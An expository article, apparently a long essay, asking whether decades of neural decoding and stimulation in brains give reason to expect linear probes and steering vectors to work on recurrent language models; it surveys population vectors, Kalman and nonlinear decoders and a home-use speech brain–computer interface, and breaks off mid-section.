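# Decoding and stimulating neural populations as a precedent for reading and steering recurrent AI systems

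## Reading and writing the activity of a recurrent system

Neuroscientists can estimate what an animal is doing, or is about to do, from the activity of a small sample of its neurons. They can also change what it does by stimulating neurons with electric current or light. Decoding has let people with paralysis control cursors and synthetic speech, and experimenters have used stimulation to alter what monkeys and mice perceive and choose. Researchers now similarly infer concepts from a language model's internal activity, and add numbers to that activity to change the text the model produces.

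Most work on language models has concerned the transformer, which computes each new word from a stored record of all the words before it. In a brain, by contrast, activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next. The same is true of a growing group of language models that carry a fixed-size memory along the text. Do decades of reading and stimulating brains give good reason to expect the same techniques to work on these models?

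### The neural state and recurrence

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) introduces the neural population state, or neural state, with an example of three neurons. If the first neuron fires once within ten milliseconds, the second twice and the third not at all, the counts (1, 2, 0) are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. This point is the neural state, and it moves as the activity changes. A recording of a hundred neurons gives a point in a hundred-dimensional space, which nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

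A system is recurrent if its next state depends on its current state as well as on new input. Write x(t) for the state at time t and u(t) for whatever arrives from outside, such as light on the retina or the next word of a text. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)).

The simplest version is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (Shenoy and Kao, 2021) uses it as the starting model of a neural population. The matrix A holds the strength with which each unit drives every unit, including itself, and the matrix B holds the strength with which each input drives each unit.

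Suppose that each of the three units keeps half of its own activity at every step and also receives half of a neighbour's (unit 1 from unit 2, unit 2 from unit 3, and unit 3 from unit 1). With no outside input, (1, 2, 0) becomes (1.5, 1, 0.5) and then (1.25, 0.75, 1). If we add 1 to the third unit at the start, the state is (1, 2, 1), which becomes (1.5, 1.5, 1) and then (1.5, 1.25, 1.25). After two steps all three units differ from the undisturbed run, although we changed only one unit, at the start. If A were zero, the disturbance would have vanished at the next step. Recurrence doesn't preserve every disturbance, though. Adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second produces a difference that halves in size at each step.

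### Two operations

Reading, in the sense that matters here, means estimating a variable as a weighted sum of unit activities:

estimate = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

With weights (3, 1, −2), the state (1, 2, 0) gives a weighted sum of 5, which might represent a hand speed of 5 centimetres per second. To find the weights, a researcher records many neural states while measuring the hand's speed, picks the weights that best predict it, and tests them on recordings not used in the fitting. Neuroscientists call the result a linear decoder, while AI researchers call it a probe.

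Writing means replacing x by x + d, where d is a change imposed from outside. Adding d = (0, 0, 1) to the state above lowers the decoder's estimate from 5 to 3, but the hand may not slow down. The researcher chose w because it predicts hand speed, and the fitting does not guarantee that the same weighted sum controls the muscles. Wang and Reid (2026) try both reading and writing on language models in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, and they therefore treat a readable direction and a direction that changes output as separate findings.

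Writing in this sense does not change the rule F. Shenoy and Kao distinguish perturbing the state x from changing the matrix A. Experimenters can change A with drugs, cooling or lesions, and the counterpart in a language model would be retraining its weights.

Researchers read brain activity with electrodes or a microscope. Electrodes pick up the voltage pulses (spikes) that neurons emit, and high-density versions can reach several brain areas with one insertion. In calcium imaging, researchers insert genes that make neurons glow more brightly when calcium enters them, which happens when they fire, and then film the glow. Both methods record a small fraction of the neurons involved, but it helps that neurons in a circuit tend to vary together. Vyas and colleagues note that ten or twenty dimensions often capture all but perhaps 5% of the variance in a recording of a hundred neurons.

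Experimenters can write activity with microstimulation or optogenetics. Microstimulation passes microampere currents through an electrode to activate nearby neurons and fibres. Optogenetics uses inserted genes to make neurons sensitive to light, so that light can excite or silence them. Neither method lets the experimenter choose d freely. Shenoy and Kao point out that imposing a pattern the circuit might have produced by itself generally requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision. Most stimulation is far less precise.

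An artificial network poses no such difficulty. Its activity is a list of numbers in computer memory, so a researcher can copy all of it and add any d whatever. The usual choice of d is a steering vector, a fixed direction that changes the output. One common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same question and opposite answers: in one the assistant consents to a change in how it speaks, in the other it refuses. The researcher averages the network's activity over the examples that show the behaviour, averages it over those that don't, and subtracts:

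d = α (mean x with the behaviour − mean x without it).

The multiplier α sets the strength and sign of the push. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) usually kept it between −3 and 3.

The method relies on the observation that many behaviours and concepts in trained networks, including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to linear directions in the space of activity, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises. Steering tends to need less data than retraining. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal activity of AI agents, calls the two operations "Representation Reading" and "Representation Control", following a 2023 framework by Zou and colleagues. These roughly correspond to w·x and x + d.

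### Residual stream and recurrent state

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, each token has its own vector. Every layer takes a linear projection of that vector as its input and adds its result back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Attention moves information between tokens by combining stored vectors from earlier tokens, and the number of stored vectors grows with the text. A state-space model such as Mamba replaces attention with a recurrent state. It updates this state by the linear rule given above, except that the matrices can depend on the current input, and the state is the same size after ten thousand tokens as after ten. Mamba also has a residual stream at each token. Its activity can therefore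 be read and written in two places, the residual stream of a single token and the recurrent state, which carries a compressed summary of all the text so far.

Whether a steering vector is added to the residual stream or the recurrent state affects how long the perturbation lasts. Researchers who steer through the residual stream normally add the vector again at every token. Paulo and colleagues could add theirs to the recurrent state once, at the last token before the model's reply. *Beyond K/V Caches* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the after-effects of a disturbance in Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model that mixes attention layers with recurrent ones. Its recurrent layers also keep a short buffer of recent inputs. The researchers set that buffer to zero, let the model process four tokens, and then restored either the correct buffer or the correct recurrent state. Four tokens later, the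 model with the restored recurrent state diverged from its normal output about a tenth as much as the model with the restored buffer (0.007 against 0.070). New tokens had already overwritten the zeros in the buffer, but much of the lasting damage was in the recurrent state.

What can be read or changed also depends on location within the system. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) combined the attention store from one text with the recurrent state from another in two small hybrid models. Each text contained its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. On at least 99% of items, the models answered with facts from the text that supplied the attention store, in the language requested by the text that supplied the recurrent state. When the researchers kept only the attention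 store, the models could still name the requested language if asked, but they kept answering in English.

Researchers developed probing and steering mostly on transformers, and a tool built for the residual stream may target the wrong part of a recurrent system. Elhage and colleagues also stress that the residual stream is linear to a degree very unusual among network designs, since layers communicate through it by projecting and adding. Probing and steering use the same two operations. They may work on transformers because of that linear structure, in which case we can't count on them to work on a recurrent state.

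The question matters in practice because recurrent layers are now common in large models. *dQwen3.5* (2026) describes the Qwen3.5 family as having three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) counts 54 recurrent layers and 10 attention layers in the 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. Methods for interpreting and steering such models have lagged behind. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, February 2026) still called the interpretability and steerability of state-space models "relatively underexplored", though Paulo and colleagues had reported two years earlier that most of the transformer techniques they tried carried over to Mamba and a second recurrent design. Models to study are becoming easier to find. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers,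 2026) announced a suite of five fully open hybrid models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, meant for research on modest hardware.

### The argument from precedent

Brains come in here as a recurrent system that people have been reading and writing for much longer. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Brains are recurrent, and they have no residual stream of the transformer kind.
2. Linear readout works in brains: weighted sums of neural activity estimate variables such as hand velocity.
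3. Stimulation works in brains: imposed changes to neural activity change behaviour.
4. Recurrent AI systems resemble brains in whatever respects make readout and stimulation work.

Therefore probes and steering vectors should work on the recurrent states of AI systems.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which people who appeal to the precedent tend to leave unstated. The second half of the first premise answers the worry about linearity, because if linear tools succeed in a system with no residual stream, they don't require one.

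The first three premises are empirical. There is strong anatomical evidence that brains are recurrent. *Active filtering* (Histed, 2025), a review of sensory cortex, cites an estimate that 50–80% of the synapses onto an excitatory cortical neuron come from other excitatory neurons less than a millimetre away. In the model of macaque visual cortex described in *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, 50.1% of a neuron's inputs come from within the same square millimetre of cortex and another 18.1% come from other cortical areas. Loops also run between areas. *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex* (Young, Belbut and colleagues, 2021) reports that in some cortical layers, incoming fibres connect more strongly to neurons that project back to the fibres' source than to neurons that project elsewhere. Recurrence is not limited to mammals,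 as *The connectome of an insect brain* also reports a nested recurrent architecture.

The presence of loops in the wiring doesn't show how much they contribute. If they contributed little, and signals did their work in a single pass from input to output, the premise would fail despite the wiring. This remained plausible until recently. Histed recalls that many careful experiments on visual cortex fitted a purely feedforward account, and that deep networks for vision manage without recurrence. In his view, stimulation experiments tipped the balance toward recurrence by showing that the local network amplified the pattern of activity when experimenters activated groups of visual neurons with similar tuning.

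The claim that brains lack a residual stream is less certain, partly because it depends on how strictly one defines the term. Monkey and mouse visual systems contain "bypass connections" that skip stages of processing, and *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) calls them analogous to a residual stream. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) consider a recurrent network in which each step adds something to the previous state, h(t) = K(h(t−1)) + h(t−1). If each time step is treated as a layer, this network is exactly a deep residual network whose layers all share the same weights. A brain that updated itself additively would therefore have something like a residual stream spread out in time. Direct evidence against the claim would be a common channel in the brain to which many areas add their results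 and from which many areas take their inputs, with little overwriting in between.

The premise of linear readout would be in trouble if decoders fit the recordings used to build them but failed on new ones, or if only elaborate nonlinear decoders could recover the variables. A need for constant refitting would weaken the premise without refuting it. A decoder can also "work" well enough to move a cursor and still reveal little about how the brain moves an arm.

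The stimulation premise has a weak form, that stimulation has some effect on behaviour, and a strong form, that it moves behaviour in the direction the experimenter chose. In support of the weak form, Histed notes that activating even a single neuron in a living animal has a small but detectable effect on behaviour. Steering an AI system requires the strong form. Evidence that stimulation mostly disrupts or confuses an animal would count against the strong form but not the weak one.

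The resemblance premise is only partly empirical, since somebody has to decide which respects matter. Shenoy and Kao list several differences between real circuits and the artificial recurrent networks that neuroscientists use to model them, including that the models typically have continuous firing rates instead of spikes and fixed connection weights instead of synapses that change. A language model is even less like a brain than those models are, since nobody built it to imitate one. The premise would be weaker if linear readout or stimulation depended on something that brains have and recurrent language models lack, and weaker still if probes and steering vectors failed when researchers applied them directly to recurrent states.

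## How decoders turn neural activity into movement and speech

Most of the evidence that brain activity can be decoded with weighted sums comes from the motor cortex, which drives voluntary movement. In the 1980s, researchers used such sums to predict where a monkey was about to reach. Later groups built brain–computer interfaces, which convert a person's neural activity into commands for a computer. The decoders in these devices have grown more complicated, partly because plain weighted sums have limitations.

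### From voltage to cursor

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys motor neurons. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech, where the researchers had also found signals related to imagined hand movements. The hardware samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. Software filters the voltage and counts a spike whenever it crosses a threshold of −4.5 times the electrode's root-mean-square voltage, a measure of the signal's usual size.

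The software then counts the spikes in bins of 10 to 20 milliseconds. Counts over such short periods are noisy. A neuron firing at 25 spikes per second produces half a spike per 20-millisecond bin on average, so more than half of its bins are empty. Decoders reduce this noise by combining counts from many electrodes, several bins, or both.

The next stage turns the recordings into features, the numbers that the decoder takes as input. Besides the spike counts, Card and colleagues use the power of the signal in the frequency band where spikes occur. They rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that an electrode with a large signal doesn't dominate. For cursor control, each 10-millisecond bin becomes a list of 256 numbers, which the decoder converts into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity.

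Fitting a decoder requires examples of neural activity paired with the intended movement, but a paralysed man has no hand movement to measure. Card and colleagues therefore asked their participant to try to move a cursor to targets on a screen. They assumed that his intended velocity pointed from the cursor to the target, and that he wanted to stay still once the cursor touched the target.

In the last stage, the user sees where the cursor goes and corrects its course, so decoding errors matter less than the decoder's raw accuracy suggests. If a decoder always sends the cursor 14 degrees to the left of where he aims, and he keeps re-aiming at the target, the cursor still closes the distance at cos 14° = 0.97 of its full speed and follows a curved path only 3% longer than a straight line. He may also learn to compensate by aiming to the right. With an error of 90 degrees, re-aiming alone would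 make the cursor circle the target without getting closer. *Brain-computer interfaces* (Yuan, Shi and Wang, 2026) describes modern systems as ones in which the user and the decoder adapt to each other through this feedback. A test on recorded data doesn't allow this adjustment, so it can rank decoders differently from a test in live use.

### The population vector

The review *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* traces the earliest of these decoders to a simple reaching task. A monkey moved a handle from the centre of a table to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on, while experimenters recorded single cells in its motor cortex. About 75% of the cells active during the movements changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. Each fired fastest for one direction, its preferred direction, and more slowly the further the movement was from that direction.

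A cosine describes this pattern. In the notation of *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, a cell with preferred direction θ_PD fires at the rate

f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

when the hand moves in direction θ. Here b is the cell's average rate over all directions, and k is how far the rate rises above b in the preferred direction. The cosine of a difference expands into a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ. Researchers can therefore find a cell's preferred direction by linear regression of its firing rate on those two quantities, the procedure in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*.

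One cell can't identify a direction. With b = 20 and k = 10, a cell that prefers 0 degrees fires at 25 spikes per second when the hand moves at 60 degrees, and also when it moves at −60 degrees. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, resolved the ambiguity by combining cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length that depends on how much its firing rate has changed. If the rate has fallen, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

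P = Σ (fᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ,

where cᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the preferred direction of cell i.

In one example, four neurons have preferred directions of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10, and the movement is at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate (spikes/s) | Change from baseline | Contribution (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
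| 0° | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5.00) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5.00) |

The contributions add up to (17.32, 10), an arrow at 30 degrees. The neurons whose firing slowed contributed as much as the ones whose firing sped up.

This works for any direction of movement. The horizontal part of each contribution is k cos(θ − θᵢ) cos θᵢ, which expands to k (cos θ cos²θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ cos θᵢ). If the N preferred directions are evenly spaced and N is at least three, the cos²θᵢ terms add up to N/2 and the sin θᵢ cos θᵢ terms cancel, so the total is (kN/2) cos θ. The same steps give a vertical total of (kN/2) sin θ. The population vector therefore points in direction θ and has length kN/2, which is 20 in the example.

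The population vector is a linear decoder. For the four neurons above, its weights are (1, 0, −1, 0) for the horizontal component and (0, 1, 0, −1) for the vertical one. These weights come directly from the neurons' preferred directions and are not optimized for prediction accuracy.

Georgopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 475 directionally tuned cells from two monkeys that reached towards eight targets in three-dimensional space. When they calculated the population vector from the firing rates that the fitted tuning curves predicted, it missed the direction of movement by 14.6 degrees on average. With measured rates, the average error ranged from 13.1 to 34.1 degrees depending on how they normalised the rates, and it was largest when they did not normalise them. The vector's direction varied less between random samples of cells as the samples grew, but this improvement levelled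 off at around 150 cells.

They also calculated the vector every 20 milliseconds, and in one example it pointed in the direction of movement 160 milliseconds before the hand moved. These calculations used firing rates averaged over five to eight repetitions of each movement, which is easier than decoding a single movement as it happens.

A year later, *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989) applied the method to a task in which a monkey had to move its arm in the direction 90 degrees counterclockwise from a light. Before the arm moved, the population vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement, at an average of 732 degrees per second. The experimenters had predicted this from the hypothesis that the monkey mentally rotates an imagined movement. But a gradual turn doesn't by itself establish mental rotation, because if activity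 related to the light faded while activity related to the movement grew, the sum of the two would also turn from one direction to the other.

### Fitting the weights to the data

Suppose the electrode never picks up the neuron that prefers 90 degrees. The remaining contributions add up to (17.32, 5), an arrow at about 16 degrees, so the decoder is wrong by 14 degrees even though the other three neurons fire without noise. The vertical component is half as large as it should be because only one neuron now contributes to it, while two still contribute to the horizontal component.

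Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that the population vector gives the correct direction if tuning is symmetric around the preferred direction, the preferred directions cover space uniformly, and a cell's baseline and modulation are unrelated to its preferred direction. Losing the 90-degree neuron makes the coverage uneven. With hundreds of cells, losing one hardly matters, and the 1988 paper describes the population vector as relatively immune to cell loss. But an implant records whatever neurons are near its electrodes, and if more of them prefer some directions than others, the population vector will be biased towards those directions.

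Least-squares decoding removes this bias by fitting the weights to recordings of known movements. With f for the firing rates and v for the movement, it finds the weights W and constant a that minimise

Σ |v − (W f + a)|²,

the total squared difference between the actual movement and the decoder's estimate. For the three remaining neurons, a set of weights that fits perfectly is (f₀ − f₁₈₀)/20 for the horizontal component and −(f₂₇₀ − 20)/10 for the vertical one. At 30 degrees these give 0.866 and 0.5, which is the right direction. The fit has doubled the weight on the 270-degree neuron relative to the weight it would have with its partner present. There is a price, because the noise of that single neuron no longer averages with another's. If all neurons are equally and independently noisy, the variance of the vertical estimate doubles.

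The fit also accounts for the tendency of neurons in a circuit to vary together. If ten electrodes pick up nearly the same signal, the population vector counts it ten times, while least squares can divide the weight among them.

Both methods still decode each moment, or each short window, separately, without using any knowledge of how hands move or how neural activity changes from one time bin to the next.

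### What a model of dynamics adds

In *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces*, Kao, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2015) compare decoding neural activity to filming a cannonball at dusk with a poor camera. Tracing the ball frame by frame gives a jagged path, but the laws of motion can be used to find a more accurate one, because the ball's position and velocity in one frame largely determine where it will be in the next.

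The Kalman filter is the standard way to use such knowledge. It assumes that a hidden state z follows a linear rule from one time step to the next, and that the recorded spike counts y depend linearly on that state:

z(t) = D z(t−1) + noise

y(t) = H z(t) + noise.

The first line is the state equation and the second the observation equation. The matrices D and H come from training data. At each step the filter predicts the new state from the old estimate, and then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the amount by which the actual spike counts differ from the expected ones:

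prediction = D × (previous estimate)

new estimate = prediction + G × (y − H × prediction).

The gain G depends on how uncertain the prediction is relative to the measurement. Suppose the state is a single number, the speed of the hand. The state equation predicts 18 centimetres per second with a variance of 4, while the estimate from the latest spikes alone is 30 with a variance of 12. The gain is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, and the new estimate is 18 + 0.25 × 12 = 21. If recordings from more neurons reduced the variance of the measurement to 3, the gain would rise to 0.57 and the new estimate to about 25. The dynamics model therefore helps most when the neural data are poor.

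In the versions most familiar from brain–computer interfaces, z holds the hand's position and velocity, and D describes how velocity changes position. Kao and colleagues instead made z a 20-dimensional summary of the neural population's activity. D then describes how that activity tends to develop, and a separate least-squares decoder converts z into cursor velocity. They fitted the model to spike counts in 15-millisecond bins, recorded while two monkeys reached for targets arranged in a circle.

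The model predicted 31% and 29% of the variance in the next bin's spike counts in the two monkeys. Smoothing past counts and assuming they would stay the same predicted 22% and 25%. This modest gain in prediction came with a larger gain in control. When the monkeys moved a cursor by neural activity alone, the decoder with dynamics transmitted 31% and 83% more information per second than the best least-squares decoder without them. Kao and colleagues had tried smoothing the least-squares decoder's inputs over various time spans, so smoothing alone can't explain the advantage. They also tested both decoders on a grid of 36 targets, which required a wider range of movements than the reaches used for training.

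All of these decoders are still linear, since the Kalman estimate is a weighted sum of present and past spike counts once the gain has settled. The extra performance came from using a model of how the population's activity evolves to set the weights on past activity. Such a model can help only if the population's past activity carries information about its future activity.

### Where the same movement has different neural states

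A linear decoder with constant weights assumes that moving along a given direction in neural space always means the same change in behaviour. Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues (2023), in *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, give evidence that this assumption often fails. They analysed recordings from a monkey that turned a pedal with its hand, forwards or backwards. For pairs of moments with almost identical pedal positions and speeds, the distance between the neural states ranged from 0.02 to 1.46 times the average distance between states, so many quite different states can correspond to the same movement. Similar neural states always went with similar movements, however, so the movement can still be recovered from the neural state.

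A weighted sum can handle this in principle if it ignores the directions in which the states differ, but it becomes less accurate when it can read only a few of the neurons. Perkins and colleagues show this with an artificial recurrent network of 1,200 spiking neurons, whose true output is a weighted sum of their spikes. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. A linear decoder reached 0.982 when it read every neuron and 0.773 when it read only 5% of them. The direction that drove the output carried only about 2% of the variance in the network's activity, so a small sample of neurons gave a poor estimate of activity along it.

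On the same 5% sample, a nonlinear decoder called MINT (Mesh of Idealized Neural Trajectories) scored 0.967, almost the same as its 0.968 with the full network. MINT doesn't look for a direction that corresponds to velocity. During training it stores a library of neural trajectories, for instance the average firing rates of all neurons at every millisecond of a reach to each target, together with the hand movement at the same moments. Decoding then takes four steps:

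1. Count the spikes of every neuron in recent 20-millisecond bins.
2. Calculate, for each neural state in the library, how probable those counts would be if the population had just followed the trajectory leading to that state.
3. Take the most probable state, and the most probable state on a different trajectory, and find the point between them that best fits the spikes.
4. Output the movement at the corresponding point between the two stored movements.

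As an example of the second step, suppose a neuron fires one spike in a bin. The probability of this is about 0.30 in a library state where the neuron fires at 25 spikes per second and 0.09 in a state where it fires at 5 spikes per second, so the spike is more than three times as likely under the first state. MINT adds the logarithms of such probabilities over all neurons and bins, so even neurons with no consistent relation to velocity help identify the state.

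Perkins and colleagues compared MINT with four other decoders on recordings from monkeys that pedalled, reached, or had their arms bumped. Two were linear decoders, a Kalman filter and a Wiener filter, the второй of which uses least squares and takes several recent bins as input. The other two were a feedforward neural network and a GRU, a type of recurrent network. MINT beat the linear decoders on every group of variables they were tested on, and scored highest of the five decoders on 11 of the 15 groups. Both neural networks did better than MINT on one dataset, in which the monkey made irregular reaches that never repeated. These tests all used stored recordings, so they don't show how much of MINT's advantage would remain if a user could see and correct the errors.

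Nonlinear decoders can still fail in situations that their training data didn't cover. When Perkins and colleagues trained decoders on pedalling in one direction and tested them on the other, every method failed, with R² mostly near zero or below. In another task, a monkey pushed against a fixed handle, and the researchers trained MINT and a Wiener filter on steadily rising and falling forces. Both decoded force well when it oscillated at 0.25 cycles per second but poorly at 3 cycles per second, even though the training data had covered the same range of forces. The researchers attribute this to neural activity entering regions that it hadn't entered during training. MINT does at least make this detectable, because the spikes become improbable under every state it can reach.

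### Speech, and the share of the language model

Speech decoders have moved further from the weighted sum. Card and colleagues' system first uses a neural network to estimate which phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) the man is trying to produce. Every 80 milliseconds, the network gives probabilities for 39 English phonemes, silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound. The network was recurrent, with five layers of 768 units, until day 600 after the surgery, when the researchers replaced it with a transformer.

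Nobody knows exactly when a man who can't speak clearly attempts each sound, so the training data contain sentences but no timings. The blank lets the decoder learn without them. The output sequence K, K, blank, AE, blank, T collapses to "K AE T", the sounds of "cat", and so do many other sequences with different timing. Training raises the total probability of the sequences that collapse to the right phonemes.

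A language model then turns phoneme probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. It first uses statistics on short runs of words to build candidate sentences, and a large language model rescores the candidates when the man finishes speaking. In simplified form, the system chooses the sentence W with the highest value of

log p(neural activity | W) + λ log p(W).

The first term measures the neural evidence, and the second how plausible the sentence is as English. The weight λ sets how much plausibility counts.

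Suppose that after the words "I need to feed the", the neural evidence favours "cap" over "cat" by 0.6 to 0.4. If the language model gives "cat" a probability of 0.02 and "cap" 0.0001, then with λ = 1 the combined score favours "cat" by more than a hundred to one. This usually corrects an error, but if the man did mean "cap", it introduces one, and the sentence on the screen still reads well. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence of accurate decoding. When the man rated the decoder's outputs, for example, he marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct and "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect.

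Restricting the words a speech decoder can choose from can substantially change its error rate. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier system that decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute. Its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence) was 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% with 125,000. The smaller vocabulary adds nothing to the neural signal, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting vocabulary, since sentences made from 50 words are probably simpler too.

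The language model can't produce the right sentences alone, however. Its only information about what the man wants to say comes from his neural activity, and without that input it would produce the same sentence whatever he was prompted to say. Choosing among 125,000 equally likely words takes about 17 bits of information. If the preceding words narrowed the choice to the equivalent of 100 words, the language model would supply about 10 of those bits, and the neural signal would have to supply the other 7. The true split varies from word to word. Scoring the phonemes before the language model acts on them would come closer to isolating the neural contribution than word accuracy does.

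### Nearly two years of home use

Card and colleagues followed one participant, who was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023, from day 25 to day 678 after surgery. For the first nine months he could use the system only when a researcher was present. From day 281 his carers could connect the equipment themselves, and average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He used it on 364 of the next 397 days. Before the implant he had communicated at 6 to 7 words per minute, through people trained to interpret his speech or by typing with a head-operated mouse.

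He communicated 183,060 sentences, or nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute. The study reports more than 3,800 hours of use with no researcher present, but that total seems to include the supervised early period (about 300 hours, judging by the daily averages) and time when the system was running but he wasn't using it. He used the system to hold conversations, run his own computer and keep a full-time job.

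The study's two headline figures, 56 words per minute and a word accuracy of over 99%, come from different conditions, although reports may pair them. The researchers measured accuracy in cued tests, where the participant tried to say sentences shown on a screen and they compared the output with the prompt word by word. In daily use there was no correct text for comparison, so he rated each sentence himself.

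| Condition | Basis of the accuracy figure | Words per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued, attempting to speak aloud | Comparison with the prompt | 30.6 | Over 99% of words correct |
| Cued, moving the mouth silently | Comparison with the prompt | 49.7 | 96.5% of words correct |
| Daily use | His own rating of each sentence | 56 | 53.3% of sentences correct at once, 12.9% after he corrected them, 26.1% mostly correct |

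In daily life he gradually switched to silent speech, which he found less tiring, so the second row is the fairer comparison with the third. The three results in the last row add up to 92%, the share of sentences the study describes as at least mostly correct. He said "mostly correct" meant that about two thirds or more of the words were right.

The daily figures look worse partly because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as incorrect. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so if each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about 68% of sentences would be free of errors. The observed share of 53.3% corresponds to a word accuracy of around 94%. This conversion is rough because sentence lengths vary and errors tend to cluster, but it is consistent with the researchers' statement that accuracy in conversation was not consistently as high as in prompted sessions. The change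 of decoder also makes the comparison less exact, since the more accurate transformer was used only for about the last eleven weeks of the period.

He had some reason to rate the sentences honestly, because he knew that the software would use his ratings to keep the decoder calibrated. He told the researchers that he pressed the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences, but they had no independent way to check. The system also monitored continuously for attempted speech, so it may occasionally have activated when he wasn't trying to speak. Accuracy figures for intended sentences don't measure such errors.

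The cursor reflects the neural signal more directly, because no language model processes the decoder's output before it reaches the screen. In a test with a fine grid of targets, the participant achieved 2.90 bits per second with the neural cursor and 0.80 when he selected targets by eye gaze. Gaze was faster with larger targets, and he kept using it for most of the buttons in the system's own menus. After neural control of his computer's pointer became possible on day 358, he used it for an average of two hours a day.

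For almost ten months, the cursor decoder was linear. It used a weighted sum of activity from 256 electrodes, which was enough for the participant's everyday computer use as long as he refitted it each day. The researchers then replaced it with a small recurrent network, which cut daily calibration from 16.9 to 9.2 minutes while control stayed as good or improved.

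## What successful decoding does not show

A weighted sum of neural activity can accurately predict hand speed without controlling the muscles. Steering a system requires knowing which activity its behaviour depends on, and successful decoding alone doesn't show this.

### How unused information becomes decodable

Suppose that activity in brain area A determines a movement, and that A sends the command to the muscles and a copy to area B. Even if nothing in B affects the movement, a decoder fitted to B may predict it as well as one fitted to A. Testing the decoder on fresh recordings won't reveal that B has no effect, because those recordings contain the copy too. The same problem arises in studies of decisions, where researchers often take a correlation between a neuron's firing and an animal's choice as a sign that the neuron contributes to the choice. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related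 activity in parietal neurons* points out that the correlation may instead come from top-down signals.

A neuron's firing rate can predict movement without causing it if a shared input affects both. For example, alertness might raise the firing rate and also speed up the hand. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) treat successful decoding as evidence of information that downstream neurons might use, and caution that a decoder is not generally a model of how the brain processes information.

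Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, give a rule for telling causal links from correlations. A link is causal only if it starts from a variable that the experimenter randomised, meaning set independently of everything else. In one example, a marmoset judges where a sound came from while experimenters record from its auditory system. The experimenters randomise the sound's position, so its effects on the neurons and on the judgement are both causal. The link between the neurons and the judgement is still a correlation, because the experimenters did not randomise the neural activity. Similarly, choosing the target at random in a reaching experiment shows that the target affects motor cortex, but the link from motor cortex to the arm is still a correlation.

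Stimulating or silencing neurons randomises neural activity, but only in the neurons the experimenter directly controls. Suppose an experimenter uses light to control neurons in area A of a mouse's brain that project to area B. Jazayeri and Afraz note that this can show that the neurons in A affect both B and the mouse's behaviour. It can't show that B affects the behaviour, since A might act through another route. Even a causal effect can mislead about function. Removing a transistor from a radio may add noise to the sound, but that doesn't mean the transistor's function is to reduce noise.

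### Silencing two areas that predict a decision

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, compared how well activity in two brain areas predicted a decision with how much the decision depended on those areas. Two monkeys watched a patch of small striped elements for about a second. The patch moved in seven pulses that varied in strength and sometimes in direction, and the monkeys reported the net direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing ramps up or down as evidence for a choice accumulates.

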